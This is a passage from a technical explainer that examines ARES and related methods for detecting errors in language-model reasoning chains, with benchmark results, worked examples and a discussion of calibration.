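Hoeffding's inequality holds even for the most variable scores possible, so estimates are usually much closer to the true value than its bound guarantees. In the three-claim example, the estimate for C after 265 runs has a standard error of only 0.023.

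### The cost in practice

At 265 runs, a ten-step chain would take 2,650 calls to the judge if every run started from scratch. ARES stores each score and reuses it when the same claim comes up with the same premises. The three-claim example needs at most seven calls however many runs there are, because A has one possible premise set, B has two and C has four.

In their experiments, You and colleagues needed only 3% to 31% of the number of samples in the bound, which for a ten-step chain would be about 8 to 82 calls per claim. The figure was lowest for short ClaimTrees chains and highest for DeltaBench, the collection of long reasoning chains, where the judge gave more intermediate scores. A score near 0 or 1 leads to the same choice in nearly every run, so the same premise sets keep coming up. The researchers spent about $600 on GPT-4o-mini for all their prototyping and experiments.

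A language model may give a different score when asked the same question again. Storing its first score removes that variation from the estimate, and the theorem then applies to the stored scores.

ARES can also use fewer runs than the bound for ε = 0.1 requires. The table shows macro-F1 for error detection with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and the numbers of runs are for a ten-step chain. PRMBench contains maths solutions with altered steps, and CaptainCookRecipes contains recipes like the omelette.

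| ε | Runs | PRMBench | DeltaBench | ClaimTrees, 10 steps | CaptainCookRecipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 265 | 0.640 | 0.708 | 0.931 | 0.633 |
| 0.2 | 67 | 0.599 | 0.697 | 0.926 | 0.631 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 0.582 | 0.694 | 0.919 | 0.621 |
| 0.4 | 17 | 0.595 | 0.687 | 0.922 | 0.640 |

With 17 runs, the loss was at most about two points on three of the datasets and 4.5 points on PRMBench. A guarantee of being within 0.4 is nearly useless on a scale from 0 to 1, but the actual errors are smaller. The estimate for C would have a standard error of about 0.09, and an error of that size would change the verdict only if τ is near the cut-off.

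Always including the base claims also reduces the number of premise sets to score. In the main experiments, You and colleagues instead included each base claim with a probability of 0.95, to avoid overloading the judge with information. This lowers the scores of correct claims. Claim 5 in the ClaimTrees example needs the starting fact and five rules, so even a perfect judge would give it a τ of only 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. In a later comparison on ClaimTrees with the seven-point scale, including every base claim worked better, with a macro-F1 of 0.971 instead of 0.929 for 30-step chains. The researchers concluded that this setting is often both accurate and efficient.

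### What the guarantee covers

The theorem guarantees that the estimate is close to τ, but τ comes from the entailment model, so the guarantee would hold even if that model were always wrong. If the model gives every claim a score of 1, for example, τ is exactly 1 for every claim. The estimates are then perfect, but every error in the chain passes. Similarly, a larger opinion poll gives a better estimate of how the whole population would answer, but it can't show whether those answers are true.

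According to the paper's abstract, ARES provides "certified statistical guarantees of its soundness" for each step. The theorem guarantees only that more sampling would be unlikely to change a step's score by much, though a reader could easily take the abstract to mean that a step with a high score is probably sound. In their limitations section, You and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly calibrated judge can make the scores unreliable, and they warn that ARES may create false confidence if it consistently misses certain types of error. A guarantee of correctness would also need steps with known labels.

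The theorem helps decide whether a verdict depends on the random draws. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and ε is 0.1. If the estimate for C is 0.67, then τ is at least 0.57 unless the sample was one of the 10% with an error larger than ε, so the exact calculation would also pass the claim. If the estimate is 0.55, τ could be on either side of the cut-off, and more runs would usually settle the verdict.

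### Absent claims and separate draws

When a run leaves out a claim, the judge simply doesn't see it. ARES does not tell the judge that the claim is false. This differs from the usual rule for combining probabilities:

P(B) = P(B given A) · P(A) + P(B given not-A) · P(not-A).

The sum for B in the three-claim example has the same form, but its second term uses the score B gets when the premises include neither A nor its negation. The judge may then factor in the chance that A is true, although ARES has already counted it in the first term.

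For example, suppose a bag holds six red balls and four blue ones, and Ana draws one without looking. Claim A says that the ball is red, and claim B says that it isn't blue. The claims are equivalent here, and each has a probability of 0.6. A judge that scores claims by their probability gives A 0.6. It gives B a score of 1 if A is among the premises and 0.6 if not. ARES then gives B a τ of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, and a third version of the same claim would get 0.94. A reasoner could therefore get a higher score for a doubtful claim by repeating it in different words.

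A strict judge of deduction avoids this problem because it gives 0 to any claim that doesn't follow. The seven-point scale is more prone to it. For example, "Sarah lives in Philadelphia" scores 0.5 on that scale, so it would join the premises in half the runs. "Sarah lives in Pennsylvania" would then score about 1 in those runs and 0.5 in the rest, for a τ of 0.75, which is higher than the score of the unsupported claim it came from.

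A rejected claim may still be true, so it makes sense to treat it as absent rather than false. Telling the judge that Sarah does not live in Philadelphia would add a premise that nothing in the passage supports.

ARES also makes a separate random draw for each claim. Suppose two claims depend on the same reading of an ambiguous question, and this reading has an 80% chance of being right. A conclusion that needs both claims should score 0.8, because the claims are either both right or both wrong. But if the judge gives each claim 0.8 whether or not the other is present, both are included in only 64% of runs. Separate draws make τ too low here, whereas treating claims as absent made it too high in the example with the balls, and the two errors need not cancel out.

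### Letting later steps count

You et al. require that later steps not affect the score of an earlier one. This keeps the check close to a proof, in which each step depends only on what came before, but it ignores some useful evidence. If a chain ends in an absurd answer, at least one earlier step is probably wrong, even if each looked fine when it was checked.

Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought*, treat a chain of reasoning as a hidden Markov model, in which a series of hidden states produces observable signals. The hidden state is whether each step is correct, and the signal is a confidence estimate for that step. The forward-backward algorithm then calculates the probability that each step is correct, given all the signals. Its forward pass carries evidence from earlier steps to later ones, and its backward pass carries evidence from later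 steps to earlier ones.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the first step of a chain has a 90% chance of being correct. Each step that follows a correct one also has a 90% chance of being correct, but once a step is wrong, every later step is wrong. Confidence is high for 90% of correct steps and 30% of wrong steps. The chain has three steps, with high, low and high confidence in that order.

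| Step | Confidence signal | Probability correct, from signals so far | Probability correct, from all three signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 2 | low | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| 3 | high | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The high confidence in step 3 raises the estimate for step 2 from 0.48 to 0.72, because step 3 can be correct only if step 2 is. Step 3 reaches only 0.70 despite its high confidence, but would have reached 0.95 if step 2 had also shown high confidence. Saravanakumar and colleagues use the term "sequential contamination" for the way one early error lowers the probabilities of all later steps.

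On MATH and GSM8K, the method cut expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 76% compared with the best simple rule. It also uses the probabilities to decide when the model should reconsider its work. This raised accuracy by 14.7 percentage points at twice the token budget, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

A plain hidden Markov model links each step to the previous one, even if the step doesn't use the previous one. In the faulty fraction chain, a sixth step claiming that 2/5 equals 0.4 would lose credibility because of the earlier mistakes, whereas ARES would score it highly because it follows from the question. The backward pass can also mislead. A propagated error such as x = 5 may show high confidence because it follows correctly from a wrong equation, and that confidence would then count in favour of the equation.

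Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, use the correct final answer as evidence. Their method, Veracity Search, labels each step true or false, so a chain of N steps has 2ᴺ possible labellings. It scores each labelling by the joint probability a language model assigns to the labels and the known answer. A wrong step stays in the chain with the label "false", whereas ARES would remove it.

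The search starts with a labelling built one step at a time, then repeatedly flips a random label. It keeps the flip if the score improves. If the score falls, it keeps the flip with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one, which helps the search escape poor solutions. On ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems, the search got 91% to 96% of the labels right across the four models tested, compared with at most 69% for methods that only prompted the model. The improvement was smaller on GSM8K, where the search got 61% to 75% of the labels right and the best prompted method for each model got 57% to 70%.

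Veracity Search requires the correct answer in advance, so Kim and colleagues also train a model on its labels to judge new chains whose answers are unknown. A correct answer can still count in favour of wrong steps, as it would in the die problem, where GPT-3.5 subtracted two wrong probabilities and got the right answer.

### Probabilities over a graph

In a dependency graph, uncertainty can pass only along the links between steps. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, apply this to questions that break down into sub-questions. Each node is a sub-question, and a link shows that one sub-question needs the answer to another. For each combination of earlier answers that comes up, they ask the model the next sub-question ten times and use each answer's share of the ten responses as its probability.

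For example, take the question of where a film's director was born. The model names Ana as the director in seven samples and Ben in three. When told that it was Ana, it answers "France" nine times out of ten; when told that it was Ben, twice out of ten. The confidence in France is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. In general, the confidence in a final answer y is

Σ Π p̂(aᵢ given the answers that node i depends on),

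where the product covers all the nodes and the sum covers every combination of intermediate answers, with the final answer fixed at y. If Ana isn't the director, the calculation puts Ben in her place, so it avoids the problem of claims that are merely absent. But the probabilities measure how consistently the model answers. A mistake that it makes ten times out of ten gets a probability of 1.

The researchers tested the method with Llama 3.1 70B on the 2,417-question development set of MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-step questions with reference graphs. AUROC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

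| Source of the confidence | AUROC | Calibration error | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states its own confidence | 0.686 | 0.271 | 48.7% |
| Agreement among ten sampled chains | 0.766 | 0.161 | 57.2% |
| Agreement, with the graph in the prompt | 0.764 | 0.238 | 56.2% |
| Probabilities over the graph | 0.795 | 0.206 | 56.8% |

Computing confidence from the graph separated right answers from wrong ones best, while including the graph in the model's prompt made little difference. Simple agreement among samples was better calibrated, because the graph method gave some wrong answers very high confidence. The graph method also helped locate mistakes. When the final answer was wrong, the node where the error started had the lowest confidence of the intermediate nodes 70% of the time.

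The advantage in AUROC didn't appear with Qwen3-32B, and on questions with four sub-questions the Llama answers had less word overlap with the reference than those from simple agreement (an F1 of 0.499 compared with 0.577). Liu, Fu and Wu suggest that wrong intermediate answers pass along the graph and cause errors in later ones. On 446 questions where Llama's own links formed a usable graph but differed from the reference, using them lowered F1 from 0.657 to 0.599 and AUROC from 0.755 to 0.738.

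Richardson, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs*, remove the need for sampling. Their language, Copper, turns a reasoning chain into a small program in which each step is true with a stated probability and if-then rules record what depends on what. Weighted model counting then adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of true and false steps that lead to an answer. In one example, a model's three steps, with probabilities of 0.86, 0.96 and 0.53, lead to the conclusion that the members of the band The Police could not make lawful arrests. That conclusion requires all three steps to be true, so its exact probability is their product, 0.44. These probabilities reflect how likely the model was to write each step, not whether the step follows from earlier ones.

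Richardson and colleagues also point out that multiplying step probabilities penalises long arguments. A model was asked whether a sea kayak fits into a normal car. It gave three steps for "no", with probabilities of 0.839, 0.99 and 0.951, and two for "yes", with 0.921 and 0.92. The steps for "no" have a higher average probability, but their product is 0.79, compared with 0.85 for "yes".

ARES has a similar tendency, and You and colleagues apply one cut-off to all the claims in a dataset. Suppose every step in a chain is correct, and the judge scores each at 0.95 if the previous claim is present and 0 if it isn't. Then τ falls from 0.95 for the first claim to 0.08 for the fiftieth. If the 0.95 reflects a real 5% risk of error at each step, the last claim's low score is appropriate. If the judge just scores correct steps too low, a cut-off that suits the early claims will reject the later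 ones. τ also depends on the score the judge gives when the previous claim is absent. If that score is 0.05 instead of 0, τ for the fiftieth claim is about 0.50.

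## How well the method finds errors

To measure how well a checker finds errors, researchers need chains in which people have already marked the wrong steps. Labellers can usually agree on the first mistake, but later steps are harder to label. In the faulty fraction chain, x = 5 follows correctly from the line above it but is the wrong answer, so a labeller could defend marking it as either correct or incorrect.

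Which method looks best can depend on that choice. Suppose a chain has ten claims, claim 4 is the first mistake, and every later claim builds on it. With a perfect judge, a checker that uses only accepted claims as premises rejects claims 4 to 10, while one that uses all earlier claims rejects only claim 4. The table gives each checker's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for wrong claims and for correct ones.

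| Labels on claims 5 to 10 | Accepted claims only | All earlier claims |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Correct | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| None, only the first error counts | full marks | full marks |

Both checkers score low here only because their definitions of an error differ from the labeller's, and neither makes a logical mistake.

### How three benchmarks label later steps

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) labels only the earliest error in each of 3,400 solutions to maths problems, most of them at competition level. If a step calculates x = 2 when x should be 3, later steps may apply valid algebra to the wrong value, and the researchers consider the correctness of such steps "ambiguous or debatable". They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mainly because no three out of up to five experts agreed on even the first error.

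Leaving out rejected claims cannot improve a checker's results on ProcessBench, which tests only whether it finds the first error. Before that error, the checker leaves out a claim only if the judge has wrongly rejected it, which can only hurt the results.

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) labels every step of 6,216 solutions, 83,456 steps in all. GPT-4o produced most of these solutions by putting errors into correct maths solutions. On average a solution has 13.4 steps, the first error comes at about step 8, and only 2.1 steps are labelled wrong. Roughly four out of five steps after the first error are therefore labelled correct. Some of these probably don't depend on the error, but so few steps are labelled wrong that the labels can include few long runs of propagated errors.

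The labels also measure something other than entailment. In one example, the task is to compute a product of four terms, and six correct steps reduce it to a product of squared sines. The altered solution then uses the formula for the sum of two sines, which doesn't help with a product. PRMBench marks steps 8 to 15 as wrong, but step 9 states the formula correctly, and steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly. The first calculation error is in step 12, which replaces an expression equal to about 1.31 with √2. Step 15 is marked wrong even though it gives the right answer, 1/8. A perfect entailment judge would accept steps 9 to 11 and be scored as wrong on them.

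About a quarter of the solutions are in two categories, redundancy and circular logic, where the wrong steps are unnecessary. A redundant step can still follow from what came before, so an entailment check should pass it.

DeltaBench contains 1,236 long chains from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, with an average of 4,418 tokens (words or parts of words). He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, divided each chain into sections, 16 on average, and paid graduates in the relevant subjects to judge every section, at a cost of about $15 per chain. The labels cover all errors rather than only the first, but according to DebugML, they don't consistently treat propagated errors as unsound. Chen and colleagues add that DeltaBench leaves out errors that the model corrected later in the chain. If a checker flags such an error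 when it occurs, that may count as a false alarm.

### The ARES experiments

You et al. tested ARES on subsets of PRMBench and DeltaBench. Because neither tests propagated errors well, they also built two datasets, ClaimTrees and CaptainCookRecipes, whose labels follow from how they constructed the chains.

In ClaimTrees, the base claims are a starting symbol and a shuffled list of rules for deriving one symbol from another. The researchers remove one rule and keep the chain that relies on it. For example, the remaining rules might be AZ → DG, DG → SG and SG → H3, with AZ as the starting symbol. The chain correctly derives DG, SG and H3, then uses the removed rule, H3 → VD, to derive VD. That step and every step after it count as wrong. The symbols have no meaning, so background knowledge can't help the judge.

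CaptainCookRecipes does the same with cooking. Its base claims list the ingredients and state which actions must come before others, and the researchers drop one ingredient at random. Any step that needs the ingredient is wrong, and so is any step that must come after a wrong one. In the omelette recipe, the egg mixture can't be finished without the missing cilantro. The rules require the cook to finish the mixture before heating the oil, so heating the oil and frying the tomatoes also count as wrong. A cook would probably carry on without the cilantro, but by the stated rules 12 of the 16 steps are unsound.

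The researchers compared ARES with a whole-chain judge, two scores each from ROSCOE and ReCEval, and the two simpler entailment methods, Entail-Prev, which uses all earlier claims as premises, and Entail-Base, which uses only the base claims. They ran all the methods with two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-4B.

Every method also needs a cut-off score below which a claim counts as an error. To set it, You and colleagues divided each dataset into five parts, chose the cut-off with the highest macro-F1 on one part, and tested it on the other four. They repeated this for each part and averaged the results. These averages therefore measure how well a checker performs after it has been tuned on labelled examples of the same kind. The paper's error margins are also somewhat too narrow, because any two of the five test sets share three-quarters of their examples.

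### One missing rule, four verdicts

The methods give clearly different results on the ClaimTrees example with the missing rule AZ → SG. The starting symbol is D8, and the table shows whether each method passed the last four claims.

| Claim | Label | ARES | Entail-Prev | Entail-Base | Whole-chain judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Derive H3 from VD | correct | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| 6. Derive AZ from H3 | correct | pass | pass | pass | pass |
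| 7. Derive SG from AZ | wrong | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| 8. Derive C6 from SG | wrong | fail | pass | fail | pass |

All four methods caught claim 7, since the judge only had to check whether the rule was on the list. Entail-Prev wrongly passed claim 8 because claim 7 was still among its premises, and the whole-chain judge also passed it.

Entail-Base got claim 8 right but rejected claim 5, which is correct. To accept claim 5, the judge has to apply four rules to get from D8 to VD, and then apply VD → H3. Entail-Base then accepted claim 6, which needs one more rule than claim 5, so its verdicts on long derivations were inconsistent.

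In the omelette recipe, ARES judged all 16 steps correctly. Of the 12 unsound steps, Entail-Base caught eight, Entail-Prev four and the whole-chain judge none. You et al. chose both examples to illustrate the method, so the averages are better evidence.

### Results on the four datasets

These are the macro-F1 scores with GPT-4o-mini. The last row gives the best of the four ROSCOE and ReCEval scores for each dataset.

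| Method | ClaimTrees | CaptainCookRecipes | PRMBench | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | 0.903 | 0.633 | 0.640 | 0.708 |
| Entail-Prev | 0.491 | 0.428 | 0.596 | 0.699 |
| Entail-Base | 0.619 | 0.589 | 0.484 | 0.594 |
| Whole-chain judge | 0.628 | 0.530 | 0.643 | 0.381 |
| Best pairwise score | 0.513 | 0.483 | 0.570 | 0.571 |

ARES has a large lead on ClaimTrees and a small one on the recipes. On PRMBench and DeltaBench, the gap between ARES and the best alternative is less than one point, well within the variation between test sets. The paper's text calls ARES the best method on both, but the whole-chain judge scored slightly higher on PRMBench.

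The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 8.2 points for ARES. Comparing ARES with the best other method on each dataset gives almost the same number, but about 85% of that gain comes from the ClaimTrees dataset. The improvement is likely to be much smaller on chains like those in PRMBench or DeltaBench.

You et al. explain ARES's near-tie with Entail-Prev by saying that natural chains contain few propagated errors and that labellers don't always mark them. If propagated errors are rare, ARES offers little benefit on such chains. If they are common but unmarked, ARES may be finding real errors that are scored as false positives. These datasets can't distinguish between the two cases.

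The whole-chain judge scored 0.381 on DeltaBench, lower than the roughly 0.42 a checker would have scored by passing every section. This was partly because the model sometimes returned the wrong number of scores for the claims it was judging. DebugML describes the whole-chain judge as matching ARES on DeltaBench, which contradicts the paper's figures.

He et al. also tested GPT-4o-mini as a whole-chain judge on DeltaBench, and it scored 37.8 out of 100. The similarity to 0.381 is a coincidence, because He et al. calculated an F1 score for the wrong sections of each chain and averaged over chains, whereas You et al. averaged over the two kinds of label. For the same reason, the 40.8 scored by GPT-4-turbo, the best model in He et al.'s test, can't be compared directly with ARES's 0.708.

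With Qwen3-4B as the judge, ARES led only on ClaimTrees:

| Method | ClaimTrees | CaptainCookRecipes | PRMBench | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | 0.723 | 0.517 | 0.636 | 0.498 |
| Entail-Prev | 0.480 | 0.384 | 0.641 | 0.506 |
| Entail-Base | 0.521 | 0.367 | 0.530 | 0.579 |
| Whole-chain judge | 0.502 | 0.366 | 0.675 | 0.494 |
| Best pairwise score | 0.473 | 0.601 | 0.554 | 0.528 |

You et al. found that Qwen3-4B often labelled the next claim as entailed whether or not it was. ARES can leave out only the claims its judge rejects, so a judge that accepts nearly everything gives it nearly the same premises as Entail-Prev, and the two methods' scores on PRMBench and DeltaBench are within a point of each other.

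### Longer chains

ClaimTrees can produce chains of any length. The table shows macro-F1 with GPT-4o-mini, with all the base claims included in every ARES run.

| Steps | ARES | Entail-Prev | Whole-chain judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.873 | 0.673 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.936 | 0.538 | 0.750 |
| 20 | 0.978 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| 30 | 0.971 | 0.387 | 0.482 |
| 50 | 0.890 | 0.340 | 0.385 |

ARES stays accurate over 50 steps, while the other two methods decline. The paper reports a score of at least 89% for ARES at all lengths, but its score on the five-step chains is slightly below that. Entail-Base also declines, from 0.824 at five steps to 0.499 at 30.

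Entail-Prev and Entail-Base fail for different reasons. Entail-Prev could hardly have done better on long chains. If a 50-step chain goes wrong halfway, a perfect judge given all earlier claims rejects one of the 25 wrong steps and accepts the other 24, for a macro-F1 of about 0.38. Entail-Prev's decline in the table mostly reflects the growing share of propagated errors, which the method accepts by design. Entail-Base has no such limit, because the base claims alone determine every label in ClaimTrees. It scored lower because GPT-4o-mini couldn't follow the longer derivations.

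The whole-chain judge also has all the information it needs, but the model has to keep track of which steps depend on the broken one, and the prompt has to make clear that those steps count as wrong. He et al. saw a similar decline on natural chains, where the models they prompted as whole-chain judges did much worse on chains of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000 to 3,000. The models were best at spotting calculation errors and worst at spotting errors of strategy. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 36% lower on its own chains than on those of other models, which is a reason not to have a model check its own reasoning.

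### Process reward models

Process reward models, which researchers train to score steps, are the main alternative to prompting a general model. Their typical weakness in 2025 was leniency. Song and colleagues measured how often several models recognised correct and wrong steps on PRMBench:

| Model | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.6% |
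| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 93.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 83.1% | 60.5% |

The first three are process reward models. DeepSeek-R1 judged only a sample of 394 solutions. No model got above 68.8 on the benchmark's overall score, which amounts to macro-F1 on a scale of 100. Human volunteers reached 83.8 on a smaller sample.

Process reward models also did poorly on DeltaBench, where the best scored 29.2. Their performance was steadier than that of prompted models as the chains got longer, because they go through the sections in order, but it was lower overall. They were more useful for ranking sections than for judging whether each one was correct. The section that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored lowest was wrong in 49% of the chains. The average hit rate for the five lowest-scoring sections was 83%, so someone who read those five in each chain would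 find most of the errors.

Progress on this kind of model has depended heavily on human labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) introduces a training method that beat an ordinary process reward model by 9.2% on ProcessBench under the same training conditions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall result because it was trained on a large amount of additional step-level data. A model trained on automatically generated step labels did very badly.

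A process reward model can also serve as the judge inside ARES. You and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B:

| Method | PRMBench | ClaimTrees, 10 steps | CaptainCookRecipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process reward model alone | 0.749 | 0.594 | 0.552 |
| With Entail-Prev | 0.736 | 0.715 | 0.546 |
| With ARES | 0.736 | 0.733 | 0.543 |

On PRMBench, the reward model did best when used by itself. It scored 0.749, well above the 0.640 that ARES got with GPT-4o-mini, so on maths solutions of this kind a specialised judge helped more than a better choice of premises. A tuned cut-off probably helped too, by correcting some of the leniency that Song and colleagues found.

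On ClaimTrees, ARES improved on the reward model by 14 points, which You and colleagues present as evidence that the method adds robustness. But Entail-Prev, which presents each claim separately with its premises, provides 12 of those points, so leaving out rejected claims adds only about two. With GPT-4o-mini on chains of the same length, leaving them out added about 40. The reward model was trained to score maths solutions, and it may not have scored the broken rule low enough for ARES to benefit.

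### Choosing between two solutions

A checker can also help choose among several answers to the same question. You et al. tested this on pairs from PRMBench, each containing a correct solution and an altered version of it. They chose the solution with the higher score, which was either the average over all steps or the score of the final step.

| Method | Final step | Average over steps |
|---|---|---|
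| Entail-Prev | 0.240 | 0.790 |
| ARES | 0.660 | 0.730 |
| Whole-chain judge | 0.250 | 0.570 |
| Entail-Base | 0.300 | 0.540 |

Using the average, Entail-Prev chose correctly slightly more often than ARES, though the margins of error overlap. The standard errors suggest a sample of only about 100 pairs. Using the final step, ARES chose correctly far more often, and You and colleagues emphasise this result as the stricter test.

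Entail-Prev's score of 0.24 is below the 0.5 expected from choosing between two solutions at random, most likely because it gave both final steps the same score in many pairs and the researchers counted ties as failures. Such ties would be natural, since the method checks only whether the last line follows from the ones before it, and both solutions may end with a valid inference. ARES has a real advantage because an earlier error can lower the score of the final step. But its averaged scores are also less likely to tie, so breaking ties at random would have narrowed the gap.

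For both methods, the average was a better choice than the final step alone. Choosing a good solution is easier than finding the errors in a bad one. Song and colleagues had process reward models choose among eight solutions to problems from two maths benchmarks. Seven models whose PRMBench scores ranged from 47.0 to 65.5 all chose a correct solution between 72.7% and 75.1% of the time, and the models' rankings on the two tasks were almost unrelated.

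### Where the gain comes from

Unlike Entail-Prev, ARES leaves out claims that the judge has rejected and uses graded scores to decide how often to include an uncertain claim. To separate these two differences, You et al. ran ARES with a judge that answers only yes or no. When all the base claims are included, this version is the same as the basic yes-or-no procedure.

| Steps | Graded scores | Yes/no verdicts |
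|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.873 | 0.891 |
| 20 | 0.978 | 0.963 |
| 30 | 0.971 | 0.969 |
| 50 | 0.890 | 0.886 |

The difference is at most two points and is not always in the same direction, so nearly all the benefit on ClaimTrees comes from leaving out rejected claims. PARC's results on maths solutions are consistent with this, since most of its gain on propagated errors came from tracing wrong premises through the graph.

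Another test supports this explanation. The researchers added steps with non-existent rules to ClaimTrees chains, but made sure no later step depended on them. ARES, Entail-Prev and the whole-chain judge all scored between 0.96 and 1.00. GPT-4o-mini could recognise a bad step with all three methods, and the choice of premises mattered only when other steps depended on the bad one.

Graded scores have little chance to help on ClaimTrees, because a rule is either on the list or not. You et al. acknowledge that the result could be different where entailment is ambiguous. They didn't report the same comparison for the recipes or the natural chains, where probable but uncertain steps are more common, so the support for carrying probabilities is still mainly theoretical.

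The judges in these experiments were small models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones wouldn't help every method equally. Entail-Prev would stay near its ceiling of 0.38 on long ClaimTrees chains with any judge. The whole-chain judge and Entail-Base could in principle reach a perfect score, because a model that can reliably follow 50 rules doesn't need the intermediate claims. ARES's lead over those two methods is therefore the part of the result most likely to shrink with current models.

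## Whether the scores match how often steps are correct

A checker is calibrated if its scores match how often steps are correct, so that about 80% of the steps it scores at 0.8 are correct. A checker can separate correct steps from wrong ones without being calibrated. If it scored every wrong step at 0.6 and every correct one at 0.7, a cut-off of 0.65 would find all the errors. But anyone who read 0.6 as a 60% chance of being correct would be misled, because every step with that score is wrong.

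The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the scored steps into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with its share of correct steps. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of the groups. Here is an invented example with 100 steps:

| Score | Steps | Correct steps | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
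| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.09.

A judge can have a low ECE without being useful. In this example, 66 of the 100 steps are correct, so a judge that scored every step at 0.66 would have an ECE of zero but couldn't identify any errors. Lin, Lan and colleagues make the same point about constant scores in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), and warn that ECE also depends on how researchers draw the groups. Putting all 100 steps into one group gives an ECE of only 0.01, because the scores that are too high offset the ones that are too low.

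The entailment model is calibrated if its score matches how often a step follows from the premises it was shown, while the entailment stability score τ is calibrated if it matches how often a claim is sound. Even a well-calibrated entailment model can produce a badly calibrated τ. In their main experiments, You and colleagues left each base claim out of 5% of runs, which lowers τ for sound claims even if the entailment model makes no mistakes. Their results don't show how well τ is calibrated, because they measured recall, precision and F1 after tuning a cut-off, and a badly calibrated score can do well on all three.

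### How a wrong score spreads

In ARES, a claim's score is also the probability that it becomes a premise for later steps, so an error in one score affects the scores that follow. A bad score on a standalone judgment does limited harm because nothing else depends on it.

Suppose each step in a chain has an 80% chance of being correct if the previous step is correct, and no chance otherwise. An overconfident judge scores each step at 0.95 if the previous claim is among the step's premises, and at 0 if it isn't.

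| Step | Real chance of being correct | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

The judge's score is 15 points too high at every step, but by step 10 τ is about 49 points too high. With a cut-off of 0.5, the checker would pass step-10 claims even though nine out of ten of them are wrong.

Small scores for unsupported claims also add up over a chain. The next table shows this for a judge that scores a claim at 0.95 if the previous claim is among the premises and at 0.05 if it isn't. It compares two chains in which every claim after the first follows from the one before it. In one chain, the first claim is sound and the checker always accepts it. In the other, the first claim is wrong and the checker always rejects it.

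| Steps after the first claim | τ after a sound start | τ after a wrong start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Every claim in the second chain is unsound, so τ should stay at 0. Instead, both columns drift towards 0.5, and after 20 steps a sampling error of 0.1 in each estimate could reverse their order. The judge makes only a small error on each step, but its scores depend less and less on how the chain began. In the ClaimTrees example with a missing rule, GPT-4o-mini gave no credit to the step whose support was missing. Such strict scoring would explain why ARES remained accurate over 50 steps on that dataset. In the omelette recipe, by contrast, the scores of unsound steps gradually rose to about 0.2.

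### What a score of 0.8 means when people disagree

Checking calibration requires a correct label for each step. These labels are usually easy to supply for algebra, but in ordinary language a score of 0.8 could mean at least three things: that the claim has an 80% chance of being true given the premises, that 80% of readers would say it follows, or that 80% of claims with this score are labelled correct. For example, ten readers might all think Sarah's evening run is 80% likely, yet all answer "yes" when asked whether it follows.

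The values on the seven-point scale are only a convention, so they don't establish whether scores match how often steps are correct. *Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (2019) instead replaced the labels of SNLI sentence pairs with annotators' estimates of how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise. The researchers found that these estimates contained distinctions lost in SNLI's three labels, and that trained models could often predict the estimates, though with clear gaps.

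*No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) describes the procedure and criticises it. The dataset has more than 60,000 pairs. Annotators used a scale with 10,000 steps, and the researchers converted each position x to a probability with the formula

f(x) = σ(β(x − 5000)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and β sets its steepness. The middle of the scale becomes 0.5, and the curve flattens towards the ends, which allows finer distinctions near 0 and 1. The paper's objection is to the assumption that one continuous scale can capture entailment, neutral and contradiction together.

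The objection matters for checking reasoning because a claim can be likely without support from the premises. "Sarah is under 100 years old" is almost certainly true whatever the premises are, so its probability should be near 1, but nothing in the passage about running shoes entails it. A judge trained on graded labels could therefore be well calibrated about likelihood and still accept claims that come from background knowledge.

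People also disagree about whether one claim follows from another. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, found that these disagreements very often persisted as they gathered more ratings and varied the amount of context. They also found that the uncertainty of the best models at the time didn't match the pattern of disagreement among people.

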